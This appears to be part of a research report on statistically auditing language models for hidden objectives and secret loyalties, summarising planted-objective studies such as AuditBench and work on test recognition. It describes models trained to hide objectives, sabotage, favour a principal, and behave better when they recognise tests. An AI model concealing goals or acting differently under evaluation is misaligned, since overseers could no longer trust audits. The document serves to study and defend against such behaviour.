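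Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed methods for both certifying and flagging. Their setting is an audit of how well a model performs for different groups of people, and the groups can overlap. To get bounds that hold for all groups at once, they use the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original one, with replacement.
2. For each group, calculate how far the new estimate lies from the original, scaled for the size of the group. Record the largest of these deviations.
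3. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest deviation exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.
4. Use that value, scaled back for each group, as the margin of error for every group.

Step 2 uses the same resampled data for all groups, so the method accounts for their overlap, unlike Bonferroni. In one demonstration, Cherian and Candès tested prediction intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time on average. They calculated bounds on this coverage for 1,275 overlapping ranges of the input and found, with 95% confidence, that it was at least 80.2% in every range of length 1.

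They use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for flagging. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and searched 58 groups defined by race, sex and age for false positive rates more than 5 points above average. They accept a weaker guarantee for flags because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. That judgment is reasonable when a flag leads to further checks, but not when it accuses a named politician of having a compromised model at their service.

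Their guarantees hold for large samples. In one simulation with a target of 10%, the chance of a false certificate was 14.5% with 100 observations and 9.5% with 1,600. The bootstrap also fails when all the counts are zero, because resampling zeros produces only zeros and makes the margin of error zero. Exact binomial bounds are safer for a plain list of candidates with small counts. The bootstrap is more useful when the auditor also wants bounds for overlapping groups, such as all mining companies and all companies from one country.

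### Measuring power on models with planted objectives

The power figures so far are calculated from an assumed favouring rate, on the assumption that the scenarios bring out the loyalty. Measuring power requires planting objectives in models, running the complete audit on them and counting how many objectives it finds. The auditor also has to run the same audit on clean models to know q₀.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published an early blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the programs that rate answers during training. They first used invented documents to teach it that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe. Then they trained it to act on 47 of these, and it also acted on the other five. They also trained it to hide the objective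 when questioned.

Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. Each did so by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of one of the data sets. The fourth team could only send the model messages. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours without finding the objective, and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

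The contrast fits the evidence that training data is the best place to look, but it rests on only four teams. By the same reasoning as for zero counts, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and one failure out of one is compatible with a rate as high as 95%. The game also included no clean model, so it could not measure how often a team would report an objective that did not exist.

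AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary chat, the agent's success rate averaged 35.5% but varied widely between behaviours. It identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. One of the 14 behaviours is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out. An auditor planning a loyalty screen should therefore measure power on loyalties rather than rely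 on an average that includes behaviours such as flattery and inventing citations.

The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers planted the behaviour as on the tools. Averaged over all sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 additional tools made the agent do worse than chat alone, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

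AuditBench also showed that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it:

- Agents neglect useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a tool for continuing plain text, the agent never used it.
- Tools distract. Agents that read summaries of Petri audits questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of these runs spent their questions on ideas taken from the summaries.
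- Agents misread the evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents took it for flattery and missed the behaviour.

An auditor has to measure the power of the whole screening procedure, including the person or agent who interprets the output. A probe that separates loyal from innocent models in a laboratory may add little once an agent has to interpret its output.

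Clean models are still rare in such tests. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the clean ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment. Zero false alarms on two clean models is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

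A larger test gives usable estimates. Suppose an auditor runs the complete screen on 30 models with planted loyalties and 30 clean ones, and it flags 24 of the models with loyalties and one of the clean ones. The estimated power is then 80% and the estimated false-alarm rate is 3%, so a clean result on a new model would lower a 10% chance of a loyalty to about 2%. But the 95% bounds allow power as low as 64% and a false-alarm rate as high as 15%. With those values, the chance would fall only to 4.5%, which is the better figure to report because it is more cautious.

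### Do planted objectives resemble real ones?

Power measured on planted loyalties applies to a real one only if it is about as hard to detect, so the estimate may be too high or too low. Marks and colleagues point out that their model's behaviour depended on facts stated outright in its training data, which may have made the audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a real objective might arise more diffusely. But both groups trained their models specifically to resist questioning, and an objective that arose by accident may lack that resistance.

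Planting an objective can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules and retrained each with a different method. The published versions had 86% of the original model's chat quality, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. Retraining largely repaired both faults. The logit lens, an interpretability tool, improved most at finding the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. They found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), where the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. These are correlations, but if the damage does weaken the logit lens, tests on damaged models would make an audit that uses it look weaker than it is. Other tools may respond differently.

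Even careful builders introduce faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models answered the user and then went on to write the user's next message. This happened because the data sets for one of the two kinds of training against confessing had a bug that put a user's message in place of the model's answer in an average of 11% of the examples. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. If they had not noticed the fault, auditors could have learned to recognise it instead of the hidden behaviour.

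Nobody knows which training method produces loyalties most like real ones, so the auditor should plant loyalties in several ways, report the screen's power for each, and rely on the lowest figure. A separate team should choose the principals and activation conditions, because an auditor who chooses them will tend to pick ones the screen already covers.

### Models that recognise tests

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and running more trajectories does not correct for this.

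Suppose a model favours its principal in 20% of real conversations, but recognises two-thirds of the tests and behaves like an innocent model in those. Its rate in the screen is then 10%, and the power of the one-stage screen falls from 81% to 4%. A much larger screen would probably flag the principal, but it would estimate the rate at 10% rather than 20%, and extra trajectories would only make the auditor more certain of that wrong estimate. If the model recognises every test, its rate in the screen equals the baseline however many trajectories the auditor runs.

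Test recognition also makes measured power unreliable. Kaur points out that if the planted models don't react to being tested and the audited model does, the measured hit rate is too high and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula indicates. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models that react to tests by accident, because test prompts look unusual, from those that do so strategically, though the two look the same within the test.

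It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models changed their compliance by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be observed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The two reassuring results also come from models not known to have been trained to evade audits.

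An auditor can at least measure how often models recognize tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often models mention a test unprompted, and separately asks them to tell test transcripts from real ones. It adds that some recognition may be unavoidable, because the high-stakes situations auditors most want to test rarely occur in current use. An auditor with access to a model's internals may also be able to counteract the effect of recognition on its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.
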